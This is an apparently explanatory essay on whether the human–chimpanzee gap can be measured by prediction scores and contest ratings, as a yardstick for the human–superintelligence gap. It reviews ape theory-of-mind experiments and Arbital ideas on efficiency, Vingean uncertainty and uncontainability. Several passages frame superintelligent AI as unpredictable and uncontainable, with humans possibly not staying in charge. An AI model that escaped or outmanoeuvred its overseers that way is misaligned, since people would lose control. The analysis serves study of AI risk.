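# Measuring the human–chimpanzee gap by prediction and contests

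## The comparison and the two kinds of measure

Most writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" to mean a possible AI that outperforms people in nearly every field. Nobody has lived alongside one, so people often convey what it would be like by saying that it would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. This compares two differences in ability, the ape–human gap between chimpanzees and people, whatever its size or kind, and the human–superintelligence gap. Calling the two gaps alike is informative only if we can find out how large each one is. A natural proposal is to measure each gap by how well the weaker side predicts what the stronger side will do and how often the weaker side wins when their interests conflict.

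Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was including chimpanzees on his lecture charts by 2008. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he argued that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, which looks like the whole scale of intelligence in daily life, is tiny compared with the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. Elon Musk used the comparison at least twice in 2026. He told *The Economist* that if AI surpasses people by far more than people surpass chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge, according to *馬斯克描繪10年後無勞動時代* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 理財周刊. But in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October, he said that people seldom go into the forest to meddle with chimpanzees, and that a superintelligent AI might have as little interest in ruling people, according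 to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 快科技.

Yudkowsky makes the fullest use of the comparison in his answer to François Chollet, the inventor of the Keras software for deep learning. Chollet had written an essay on why an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is impossible. He held that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so no one can raise it arbitrarily by improving a brain alone. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why the same argument would not prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans have walked on the Moon. The comparison serves here as a counterexample, which requires only that the ape–human gap exists and is big, not that anyone measure it. But the reply also makes a claim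 about size. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that was then unknown. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a human and a chimpanzee similar but much larger. Like Musk's statement, this is a claim about relative size, which raises the question of what quantity is being compared.

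Critics have pressed exactly this point. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that speakers invite listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has said what "smarter" means. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in a 2015 radio interview explained human power over other animals by intelligence and pointed to the gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock replies that the gorilla supplies a picture of helplessness without showing which capacities produce it. (There is also the worry, raised in the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one.)

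An ordinary test, in which an examiner sets everyone the same tasks and counts the passes, is one way to supply the missing meaning. Each score depends only on that party's own performance, so the examiner can rank parties who have never met. But people write the tests, and a chimpanzee would fail nearly all of a human examination while a sufficiently able machine would pass nearly all of it. Neither result would show how far the candidate's ability is below or above the level of the exam.

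A relational measure, by contrast, exists only between two parties. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, draws a related distinction between properties with absolute and relative thresholds. An example of an absolute property is whether an AI's model of the world includes the fact that it runs on hardware with an off-switch, since the answer doesn't depend on how clever humans are. Whether an AI can do things that people did not think of is relative, because it depends on the people.

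Relational measures do not require a common examination, but their results do not carry over to third parties without further argument. They can also fail to distinguish between two parties who are both far more capable than the one they are compared with. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. If that is right, any measure taken from the chimpanzee's side may rate the two men as equal. People who tried to rank two superintelligences by how baffling they found them could have the same problem.

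### Prediction and contests

Two kinds of relational measure are relevant here. In prediction measures, one party forecasts what the other will do, and a score records how much better than chance the forecasts are. The score can be interpreted only if the options and the time span are stated, because guessing which of two doors a keeper will use in the next minute is a different task from guessing what the keeper will do this year.

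The standard way to score a forecast is by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI developers use this rule to train models to predict. To measure from chance when there are *n* equally likely options, the score is log₂(*n* × *p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the option that came up. With 20 options, a forecaster who knew nothing would give each one 5% and score 0. A forecaster who gave the right option 40% scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, one who gave it 100% scores about 4.3, and one who gave it only 2.5% scores −1. The prediction score is the average over many forecasts.

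Contest measures count wins, which works well only while both sides sometimes win. A record of a hundred to nothing is compatible with both a moderate advantage and an enormous one. A handicap, meaning a disadvantage given to the stronger player so that the two win equally often, makes the size of the advantage measurable again. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the same supplement, gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would probably still beat most people after giving up a rook. The wider the difference in skill, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even. *Advanced agent properties* extends the idea beyond games, with an AI that starts from $1,000 and takes over the stock market in a month. Nobody has run that contest, but it has the same form, with a material disadvantage large enough to offset a cognitive advantage.

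### Efficiency

Some of the most careful definitions in both families are in a group of entries on Arbital, and Arbital's index lists Yudkowsky as editor of the ones on efficiency, Vingean uncertainty, uncontainability and rich domains. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* contains the strictest of them. An agent is efficient relative to someone, within a domain, if it never makes a real error there that this person could systematically predict in advance. The definition has two parts:

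- Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. The weaker party cannot predict any directional bias in the agent's estimates.
- Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. By the agent's own preferences, its strategy always does at least as well as the best strategy the weaker party can think of.

Neither part requires perfection. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a person could not foresee that its estimate would be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that revealed the bias to correct it. Similarly, the price of a heavily traded share is often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably tell in which direction.

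Instrumental efficiency can be used to forecast what an AI won't do. Suppose someone claims that a very capable AI will follow plan X, and a listener can think of a plan Y that seems to achieve the AI's goal better. If the AI is efficient relative to the listener, then either it will not follow X, or Y has a flaw the listener missed, or X is better than it looks. The listener still cannot say that the AI will follow Y, because there may be an even better plan Z.

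Efficiency requires a wider gap in ability than winning does. A moderately better chess player will usually win but will still make blunders that the loser correctly recognizes as blunders. The loser does better to doubt their own analysis of a bad-looking move only when the gap is much larger. Efficiency is also relative. Carlsen is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs such a strong property, since neither the danger nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when it becomes better than people in every respect. Someone replied, agreeing that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. How often strong players make errors that weaker players can exploit is an empirical question.

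### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone who cannot predict an opponent's moves may still be able to predict the outcome. Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they must have been unable to predict them, but they knew that it would steer towards positions in which it won. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state, in which a person is unsure of a cleverer agent's next action but confident of the outcome it will bring about. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write a story about a character far cleverer than himself.

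The entry separates these two things with a thought experiment. An observer plays against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down odds for every legal move. An observer who has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose can honestly give each one 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the odds the observer would have written down for Deep Blue in the same position. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each move from either opponent. If those odds are 5% on every move, the prediction score is zero against both. Yet any competent amateur would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat a player that moves at random.

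A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold both expectations. It would multiply the odds along every possible line of play, add up the lines that end in a win, and get the same chance of winning for both opponents. People cannot do that calculation, and their confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing how it chooses its moves.

The difference is clearest when a move is surprising. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it has estimated a higher chance of winning from *z* than from every other move. If the observer thought *z* unlikely, then seeing it is evidence that *z* is better than it looked, and the observer should expect to do worse than before. When RandomBlue plays the same *z* at the same odds, it has only picked at random a move that the observer had good reason to think poor, so the observer should expect to do better than before.

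The two quantities to measure are the forecast of actions and the forecast of outcomes, and a low score on one does not imply a low score on the other. Forecasting also does not always get harder as the horizon (how far ahead a forecast reaches) grows. In a game against Deep Blue, for example, the result forty moves away is easier to predict than the next move.

### Uncontainability and rich domains

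An opponent can also be hard to predict without being better. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do. The classic cause is superior intelligence, but an AI could also search strategies that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are. Many anecdotes about programs that did something astonishing fit this second case. Prediction scores should therefore be read alongside contest results.

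Uncontainability also depends on how the domain is defined. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but not in the surrounding room, because the novice knows it will not knock over the pieces. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategies can draw with a perfect player, whose greater skill then gives no advantage.

Noughts and crosses, as a pure game, lacks richness. A domain is rich, relative to some party, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that party to search out all the best strategies, and the known rules do not let the party set firm limits on what can happen. In this sense, noughts and crosses against a live opponent, whom one could bribe or distract, is richer than chess or Go as pure games. *Advanced agent properties* adds that extra thinking must be able to improve the result. If there is only one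 good solution and nothing about the other options helps a search move towards it, a superintelligence may do no better than a person.

Strong uncontainability goes further, because the agent knows facts that the weaker party does not and can use them to build strategies the weaker party would not recognise as solutions even after seeing the plan. The air conditioner is the standard example. *Strong uncontainability*, the entry on this idea, gives reasons for and against expecting superintelligent AI to have the same advantage over people. The reasons for are that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and that people in earlier centuries, who had the same brains as ours, could not work out the limits of what later centuries could do. The reason against is that some domains seem well understood, and nobody expects even an arbitrarily clever agent to turn lead into gold with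 ordinary chemical reagents.

The entry ends with the question of whether a superintelligence might have powers that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, "as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner". This differs from the historical case, because a teacher could explain the missing physics to the visitor from 1517, but no lesson would make the chimpanzee understand a compressor. If the ape–human gap is of that kind, it goes beyond strong uncontainability as defined, and progress between two human centuries is a poor guide to it.

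### A weaker party that does not know the game

The observer in the RandomBlue example knows the legal moves, what counts as a win, and that his opponent's programmers built it to win. The definition of instrumental efficiency requires similar knowledge, because nobody can compare strategies "by the agent's own preferences" without some idea of those preferences. Yudkowsky relaxes this requirement in a passage about a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. A human engineer who saw its superconducting cables could infer that its makers were intelligent and that it moves energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for, but only because he already knows what a superconductor is good for.

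A chimpanzee may know neither the game nor the goal, and efficiency relative to it is then too easy to achieve. A party that forms no expectations about another's errors cannot predict them, so almost anyone is efficient relative to a goldfish, for example. Efficiency relative to a chimpanzee is worth reporting only where chimpanzees form expectations about people.

Vingean uncertainty may even be reversed for a chimpanzee predicting humans. A person playing Deep Blue can predict that it will win, but not its next move. A captive chimpanzee might learn quite well that a keeper who picks up the bucket will come to the hatch, yet have no idea that the keeper is preparing to move the chimpanzee to another zoo, so it would score well on the action and zero on the outcome. A chimpanzee also cannot write down odds, so an experimenter has to infer its forecasts from where it looks or reaches among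 options the experimenter chose.

Contests are less demanding in this respect, because one side can lose without knowing it is in a contest. When a vet darts a chimpanzee from behind a fence, a bystander can judge who won. But the bystander judges by the vet's aims, and the winner might be different if judged by the aims of a chimpanzee that cared only about the fruit it was eating at the time.

People facing a superintelligence could be in the position of either weaker party. If they know what the system is trying to bring about, and the domain has no important rules they have missed, they are like Deep Blue's opponent, who can't predict its moves but is right to be confident about the result. If they are mistaken about the system's goal, they will be confident of the wrong outcome, and correctly predicting a series of its actions, as with the bucket and the hatch, would not correct their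 mistake.

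## What chimpanzees can predict about people

Before scoring a chimpanzee's predictions about people, an experimenter has to decide whose action it should predict, which options count, how far ahead it must predict, and how often a guesser who knew nothing would be right. Suppose a keeper brings food to one of two hatches. A minute before he does, the chimpanzee picks a hatch to wait at. If the keeper uses both equally often, a guesser will be right half the time. But if he uses the left hatch on four days out of five, a chimpanzee that always waits on the left will be right 80% of the time without noticing anything he does that day. The chance level should therefore be based on how often he uses each hatch. In general, the prediction score is the average of log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and *q* is the probability the guesser would have given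 it. With *n* equally likely options, *q* is 1/*n*, and the formula simplifies to log₂(*n* × *p*).

An experimenter who reads a chimpanzee's forecasts from its looks or choices can count how often they are right. Say that an ape is right in a share *a* of the trials, with two equally likely options. The experimenter can treat each look or choice as a forecast that gives probability *a* to the option the ape favours and 1 − *a* to the other. The average score, or the information gained over chance, is then

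*S* = *a* log₂(2*a*) + (1 − *a*) log₂(2(1 − *a*)) bits.

An ape that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits per forecast. The score rises steeply with accuracy, from 0.03 bits at 60% to 0.53 at 90% and 1 at 100%. With *n* options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the score is *a* log₂(*na*) + (1 − *a*) log₂(*n*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1)). An ape that is right half the time scores nothing with two options, 0.08 bits with three, and 1.2 bits with twenty.

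This measures the information in the ape's look or choice, which may be less than the ape has. For example, an ape can expect the keeper at the left hatch and still stare at the bucket in his hand. The result also depends on which behaviour the experimenter counts. Experiments on apes have used the first look, the share of looking time, the box an ape opens and the time it waits before moving, and these measures do not always give the same result.

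### Three ways of failing to predict

Someone who says that chimpanzees cannot predict people may mean that their forecasts are no better than chance. Showing that they have zero skill takes many trials. In 20 choices between two options, an animal must be right at least 15 times before the usual statistical test rules out guessing, and in 100 choices at least 61 times. So a small experiment can find "no difference from chance" even if the animal has a fair amount of skill.

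Or the speaker may mean that the forecasts beat chance but are too weak to be worth acting on. Whether they are worth acting on depends on the stakes as well as on the score. If acting on a right forecast gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, the ape gains on average only when it is right more often than *L*/(*G* + *L*). An ape that is right 60% of the time gains on average by acting if *L* is no larger than *G*. If *L* is twice *G*, it has to be right 67% of the time to break even, so it does better to ignore its forecasts and will then behave just like an ape that has none.

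The speaker may also mean that chimpanzees have no notion of the thing to be predicted. Nobody can get a chimpanzee's forecast of whether the keeper will file transport papers today, so there is no score to report. An experimenter can always make an animal choose between two boxes, but it will pick the right one half the time whether it doesn't understand the question or understands it and doesn't know the answer. Only further evidence can distinguish these cases, such as good results from the same animals when the experimenter uses the same boxes to pose a question they do understand.

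### Where a person is going

Chimpanzees anticipate some of what people do. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022), a review of 25 years of research, describes one of the clearest cases. A person sat on a stool and gave a chimpanzee food. A second bucket, from which the chimpanzee had also received food in the past, stood some metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards that bucket, the chimpanzees rushed there ahead of him. On other trials, just before he stood up, a call came from a walkie-talkie lying in the same direction, or a colleague threw him a clipboard that landed short. He then made exactly the same movement, but the chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they expected him to fetch the walkie-talkie or the clipboard.

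The prediction reaches a few seconds ahead, and there are in effect two options, the bucket or the object on the floor. The experimenters measured delay, so the result can't be converted into bits. It does show that a chimpanzee can use what has just happened to a person, and not only his movement, to predict where he will go.

Tomasello reviews other experiments with similar results. In an eye-tracking study, apes learned that a human hand usually reached for one of two objects. When the objects changed places, the apes looked at the same object in its new position before the hand reached it. They made no predictions when a mechanical claw did the reaching. In another study, a person was sometimes unwilling to hand over food (for example, he teased the chimpanzee with it) and sometimes unable to (for example, he kept dropping it). The chimpanzees were patient when he was clumsy and grew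 frustrated when he teased them. Patience makes sense only if food may still come, so the difference in their behaviour amounts to a rough prediction of whether they would get it.

Evidence is mixed on whether chimpanzees can predict what an individual will prefer. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025) review one study in which chimpanzees expected two people with opposite tastes in food to choose the food each liked, except when the people could not see what they were choosing. A later study tested all four great ape species. To succeed, the apes had to take the food they liked less, because a person with the same tastes had already chosen. They failed, but this may have been because they could not resist the food they preferred.

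Their own experiment replaced people with animals on a touchscreen. A virtual gorilla chased only dogs and a virtual elephant chased only rabbits, and both were always faster than the chimpanzee's own invisible character. After watching nine sessions of this, six chimpanzees had to choose between a dog and a rabbit with one of the competitors present. A chimpanzee that foresaw the competitor's choice would have chosen the other animal. All six performed at chance over roughly a hundred test trials each, enough to rule out accuracy near 75%. Nine more chimpanzees then took an easier version, which they could have solved by remembering which pairings had always ended in a loss. Eight performed at chance and one did worse.

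Even with this many trials, the zero is hard to interpret. Some of the chimpanzees hit the image of the competitor when it beat them to the prey, so they may have taken it for a rival. But all six in the first version strongly favoured one side of the screen, which earned a reward about half the time, and perhaps they saw no reason to try harder. Losing to a virtual gorilla also has much milder consequences than losing to a dominant chimpanzee, so even a useful forecast might not have been worth the effort.

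### What a person knows and wrongly believes

To predict what a mistaken person will do, one has to expect them to act on what they last saw or were led to think, rather than on the facts. Psychologists treat this as a test of "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states such as wants, knowledge and beliefs to others. Apes had failed such tests for years. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed films to 41 apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans) while an infrared camera tracked their eyes.

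In the first film, someone in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man goes behind a door to fetch a stick, and King Kong runs away while he is gone. When the man returns and walks up between the haystacks, an eye tracker records for 4.5 seconds which one the ape watching the film looks at first. The correct choice is the haystack where the man last saw King Kong. In one version King Kong changes haystacks while the man is watching, and in the other only after the man has left, so an ape that always looked at King Kong's last hiding place would be right in one version and wrong in the other. A second film told a similar story with a stone under one of two boxes. To check that the man's walk and gaze did not reveal which side he would choose, the researchers showed only those moments to 12 people, who could not tell.

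More apes looked at the right place than at the wrong one, but not by a wide margin. On the first film, the result was only a trend. When the same apes saw it again, with the two versions swapped between them, 19 looked first at the right haystack and 12 at the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined result from both rounds was statistically significant. The clearest figures come from the 22 apes that had looked ahead correctly in at least one late practice trial. Over the two films, they averaged 0.95 first looks at the right place and 0.41 at the wrong one, so about 70% of their first looks were right.

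About a quarter of the apes looked at neither place and so made no forecast, according to *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017), a commentary on the experiment. When the researchers swapped the roles so that King Kong did the searching, 28 of the 41 apes looked at neither haystack, apparently because they kept watching King Kong. The films ended before the man struck or reached, so a "right" forecast here is one that matches what a man with his belief could be expected to do.

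*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) had apes act instead of look. A man put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant then moved it to the other box and locked both. The man pulled at the lid of the first box, now empty, gave up with a helpless gesture, and pushed both boxes towards the ape, which had learned to unlock them. If he had been out of the room during the switch, he presumably wanted the object, and the ape could help by unlocking the other box. If he had watched the switch, he knew the box he was pulling at was empty, and presumably wanted to open it for some other reason.

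The 34 apes unlocked the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the switch and in 53.1% when he had seen it. In a second experiment, they unlocked it in 72.0% of trials when the man had missed the switch and in 50.1% when he had no idea where the object was. This makes it less likely that the apes were following a rule such as "a person who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it", because they would then have acted the same way in both conditions.

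Across both conditions of the first experiment, the apes gave the appropriate help in about 62% of trials. A score based on the 76.5% alone would be misleading, because an ape that simply liked fetching objects would be right every time the man had missed the switch and wrong every time he had seen it.

When a man tugs at a box he knows is empty, adults and 18-month-olds conclude that he wants it open. The apes performed at chance (53.1%), as 16-month-olds do. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that the apes may have found it hard to infer a goal with no object in view, but they also allow that half may have settled on one goal and half on the other. A score near 50% therefore might not mean that the apes failed to infer a goal.

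*Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008) had earlier given a more negative answer on belief. In its experiment, the opponent was another chimpanzee. An experimenter put food under two of three buckets while the subject watched, but let the rival see only one of the pieces. The rival then chose a bucket while the subject could not see, so the subject had to choose without knowing which food was gone. A subject that foresaw the rival's choice would go for the piece the rival had not seen. Ten chimpanzees did so in 62 of 120 trials. They went for the piece the rival had seen in 43, and for the bucket that never held food in 15. When they chose before the rival, with both pieces still there, they split almost evenly between the two, 57 to 58.

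Eight chimpanzees then played a version that tested belief. The rival saw the experimenter put good food under one bucket. Behind a screen, the experimenter then either moved the food to a different bucket or lifted it and put it back. A rival who had missed a move would go to the wrong bucket, leaving the good food. Six-year-old children took advantage of this. The chimpanzees went for the good food more often when the rival had not seen the final placement, but whether the food had changed places made no difference, so they were not using the rival's mistake.

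Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes act on a person's ignorance. Three male bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. The bonobo got the food if a second person, sitting opposite, turned over the right cup. This partner either watched the food being hidden through a window in a barrier or had his view blocked, then waited ten seconds before turning over a cup. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden. The odds of pointing for an informed partner were 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one. For example, a bonobo that pointed in 70% of trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 40% with an informed one.

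The pointing makes sense if the bonobos predicted that the man, without help, would probably turn over the wrong cup. The sample was tiny, and the animals were bonobos used to people. One of them, Kanzi, repeatedly pointed and tapped to get the man's attention, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos Can Tell When a Human Doesn’t Know Something*. In the same article, Krupenye says it remains unclear whether the bonobos know that pointing changes what someone thinks.

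### Reading behaviour or reading minds

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has argued for decades that chimpanzees may predict others by behaviour reading, using learned links between visible cues and actions without any notion of what others see, want or believe. This objection applies to all the results above. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of a rule that an agent will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. An animal with enough such rules could behave very much like one that understands seeing.

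Povinelli's own experiments gave reasons to doubt that chimpanzees reason about what others see. In the 1990s he and Timothy Eddy found that young chimpanzees would beg from a person who had a bucket over his head. For *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (2002), Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees to check a famous finding by other researchers that a subordinate chimpanzee competing with a dominant one preferred food that a barrier hid from the rival. The subordinates did end up with more of the hidden food, but this could happen simply because the rival took the food it could see. They did not reliably choose the hidden food first, and those that tended to do so were just as ready to go behind barriers that hid nothing from the rival. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that "no predictive power is added" by supposing that chimpanzees reason about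 what others see.

Kaminski and colleagues dispute both the result and the explanation. They argue that the testing area was too small, which changed the nature of the competition, and they point to a later replication that used the original spacing and got the original result. They also argue that begging is a poor test because chimpanzees do better when they compete for food than when they have to cooperate. For example, chimpanzees will approach food out of a human competitor's sight. The researchers' bucket game was meant to exclude the possibility that chimpanzees avoid any food a rival has looked at. If the chimpanzees followed that rule, they would have avoided such food even when they chose first, but they didn't avoid it then.

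No single control can exclude every rule. The King Kong films, for example, do not exclude the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. This rule gives the right answer in both versions, and an ape could have learned it from a lifetime of watching others look for food. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using a new object, so the apes could not have learned a rule about it. Each of 47 apes first had a few minutes with a white cloth barrier. Some had an opaque cloth and others had one they could see through from close up, but the two looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hides behind such a barrier while King Kong moves a stone and takes it away. Only an ape's own experience with the cloth could suggest whether the man saw this.

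Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the stone, but apes that had experienced it as see-through did not. This is the pattern to expect if the apes used their own experience to work out what he could see. First looks did not show the same preference, as 7 apes in the opaque group looked first at the correct box and 6 at the other. Kano and colleagues had planned to use both measures, and they cite studies in which looking time gave more consistent results. Still, the best answer to the behaviour-reading objection rests on one of two measures, with 30 apes in the analysis.

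Even researchers who reject Povinelli's general view disagree about belief. Tomasello holds that apes understand goals, perception and knowledge and use this understanding flexibly, but he doubts that looking patterns can show an understanding of belief. By his account, apes have consistently failed tests that require them to respond appropriately to a false belief. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, take the opposite side. They cite a follow-up in which apes stopped looking ahead when inanimate objects replaced the actors in the films, and they count the box-opening experiment as an active test that apes passed. They also describe two studies with the same design but opposite results: in one, apes failed when a helper had a false belief and passed when she had a true one, and in the other they did the reverse. Belief tests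 give only a weak basis for a number because their results depend so much on details.

### What the score does not settle

Most of this dispute does not affect the prediction score, because a chimpanzee that predicts correctly by following a rule earns as many bits as one that does so by understanding beliefs. The table applies the two-option formula to the experiments that report suitable figures, leaving out trials in which an ape chose neither option.

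| Experiment | What the ape had to work out | Right | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupenye and colleagues, repeat of the first film | Where a deceived man will strike | 19 of 31 | 0.04 |
| Krupenye and colleagues, 22 apes, both films | Where a deceived man will strike or reach | about 70% | 0.12 |
| Kano and colleagues, opaque barrier, first looks | Which box a deceived man will try | 7 of 13 | 0.00 |
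| Buttelmann and colleagues, first experiment | Which box a man wants to have opened | about 62% | 0.04 |
| Kaminski and colleagues, rival chooses first | Which food another chimpanzee has taken | 62 of 105 | 0.02 |

These scores are low, and part of them is luck. Someone guessing by coin toss will seldom be right exactly half the time, so over *N* trials they will appear to score about 0.72/*N* bits on average. For 31 looks that is 0.02 bits, half of what the apes scored on the repeat of the first film. In the bucket game, when six-year-olds playing against an adult chose a baited bucket, they avoided the food their opponent knew about in about 76% of cases. Adults playing against adults did so in about 84%. These rates come to 0.21 and 0.38 bits. Much better forecasts than the chimpanzees' are therefore possible in this game, although each species was predicting its own members.

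The low group scores may also hide able individuals. Each ape gave only one or two looks in the King Kong films, so the percentages describe the group. If every ape had a 61% chance of being right, each would score 0.04 bits. But if about a fifth of them knew the answer for certain and the rest guessed, the group would still be right 61% of the time, and the average score would be about 0.2 bits. Distinguishing these two cases requires testing the same animal repeatedly, which gives it a chance to learn the answer.

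The dispute matters when someone extends a score to new situations. A chimpanzee that relies on rules should do well where its rules apply and drop to chance where the cues are new, while one that understands what people see or want should keep some of its skill. A score from a zoo where the animals have watched keepers for 20 years may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would predict a stranger, or a keeper with unfamiliar equipment. Whoever reports a score should also report how familiar the situation was.

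### Plans and purposes that chimpanzees do not share

In these experiments, the apes only had to predict a single action within seconds, such as hitting an enemy or taking a stone from under a box. A chimpanzee might do or want these things itself. This may matter because there is evidence that chimpanzees predict others partly by assuming that others share their own preferences.

In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) fixed two bread sticks of equal length to a board so that one looked longer from a rival's side. The rival, another chimpanzee, chose first and in secret. The subjects took the longer-looking stick less often than when they were alone, as if they foresaw that the rival would have taken it. But when alone they preferred that stick, although they could see that both were equal. In a follow-up designed so that the chimpanzees had no preference when alone, they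 also chose at random after the rival. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees had attributed their own preference to the rival, whereas six-year-old children had understood that the rival saw the sticks differently.

An animal that predicts others from what it would do itself will do well as long as they want what it wants. A chimpanzee can predict in this way that a person will go after a grape. It will make no prediction, or a wrong one, about a person who is taking blood to test for a virus. In the closest experimental case, the man tugged at a box he knew was empty, and the apes performed at chance.

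The experiments above also don't test whether apes can foresee a person's plan when it has several steps, and Tomasello describes no such experiment in his review. He does report that human-raised chimpanzees copied a person who turned on a light with his foot, but not when his hands were full. In the second case, they seem to have understood that he used his foot only because he had to, which is something about how a person chooses means to an end. In the bucket game, adults who chose first took the food that their opponent also knew about in 99 of 156 trials, and so kept the safe piece for their next turn. The chimpanzees showed no such preference. But this tested how players planned their own next turn, and Kaminski and colleagues suggest that the adults' advantage may lie in handling the future or probabilities rather than in understanding others.

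Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo, gathered stones hours before visitors arrived, so a long horizon alone does not rule out prediction. But visitors arrive daily, and an animal can learn a routine without any idea of its purpose. To test whether a chimpanzee can foresee a plan, an experimenter would need sequences of actions that the ape had never seen, with the same first steps leading to two different ends, and a way for the ape to bet on one of them. Each sequence could be used only once per animal, since after that the ape might simply remember how it ended. The common view that chimpanzees cannot foresee human plans may well be right, but until someone runs such a test, there are no scores to support it.

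### How well people understand chimpanzees

People's ability to predict chimpanzees has been tested much less in this way. The largest experiment, reported in *Towards a great ape dictionary* (Graham and Hobaiter, 2023), tested whether people understand ape gestures. In an online game, 5,656 people watched videos of chimpanzee and bonobo gestures and chose the meaning of each from a set of options. The 20 videos covered ten of the most common gestures. People without training understood them, and telling them what the apes were doing at the time improved their answers only slightly. Graham and Hobaiter suggest that humans may have inherited this understanding or may be using more general abilities.

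The game did not test whether people could predict what an ape would do next, though knowing what a gesture means helps with that, because an ape that asks for food will probably take it. The gestures also came from a repertoire that great apes largely share, so the game tested people where chimpanzees are easiest for them to read. In a fair counterpart to the King Kong films, people would watch a chimpanzee with a false belief about where its food is and predict where it will search. They would presumably do very well, since they could reason that it will look where it last saw the food.

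Researchers begin every experiment with a forecast of what the apes will do, and they are often wrong. Townrow and Krupenye correctly predicted, in a forecast registered in advance, that bonobos would point more often or sooner for an ignorant partner. Rapport Munro and colleagues expected their chimpanzees to avoid the competitor's favourite prey, but none of the 15 did so reliably. In 1997 Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understand the mental states of others. Tomasello has since helped to overturn that conclusion for goals, perception and knowledge.

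The researchers chose these hard cases because nobody knew the answer. In simpler cases, people can predict what chimpanzees will do well enough to design experiments around their predictions. When Rapport Munro and colleagues planned their first experiment, they expected the chimpanzees to catch prey as reliably as they had in training, so they assumed the animals would almost always go for one of the two prey on the screen. The chimpanzees never failed to do so during that experiment.

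## How contests become ratings, and when no rating exists

A win is easier to score than an ape's glance, and for games there is a standard way to turn wins into a measure of how much stronger one side is. Ernst Zermelo published it for chess in the 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Arpad Elo later proposed the closely related system that chess players still use, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each player gets a number, the Elo rating. If one player is rated *d* points above another, their expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, is

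*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 700 gives 0.98. Large leads are easier to grasp as odds, which are 10^(*d*/400) to one for a lead of *d* points. The odds are ten to one at 400 points and about 56 to one at 700, and every further 400 points multiplies them by ten.

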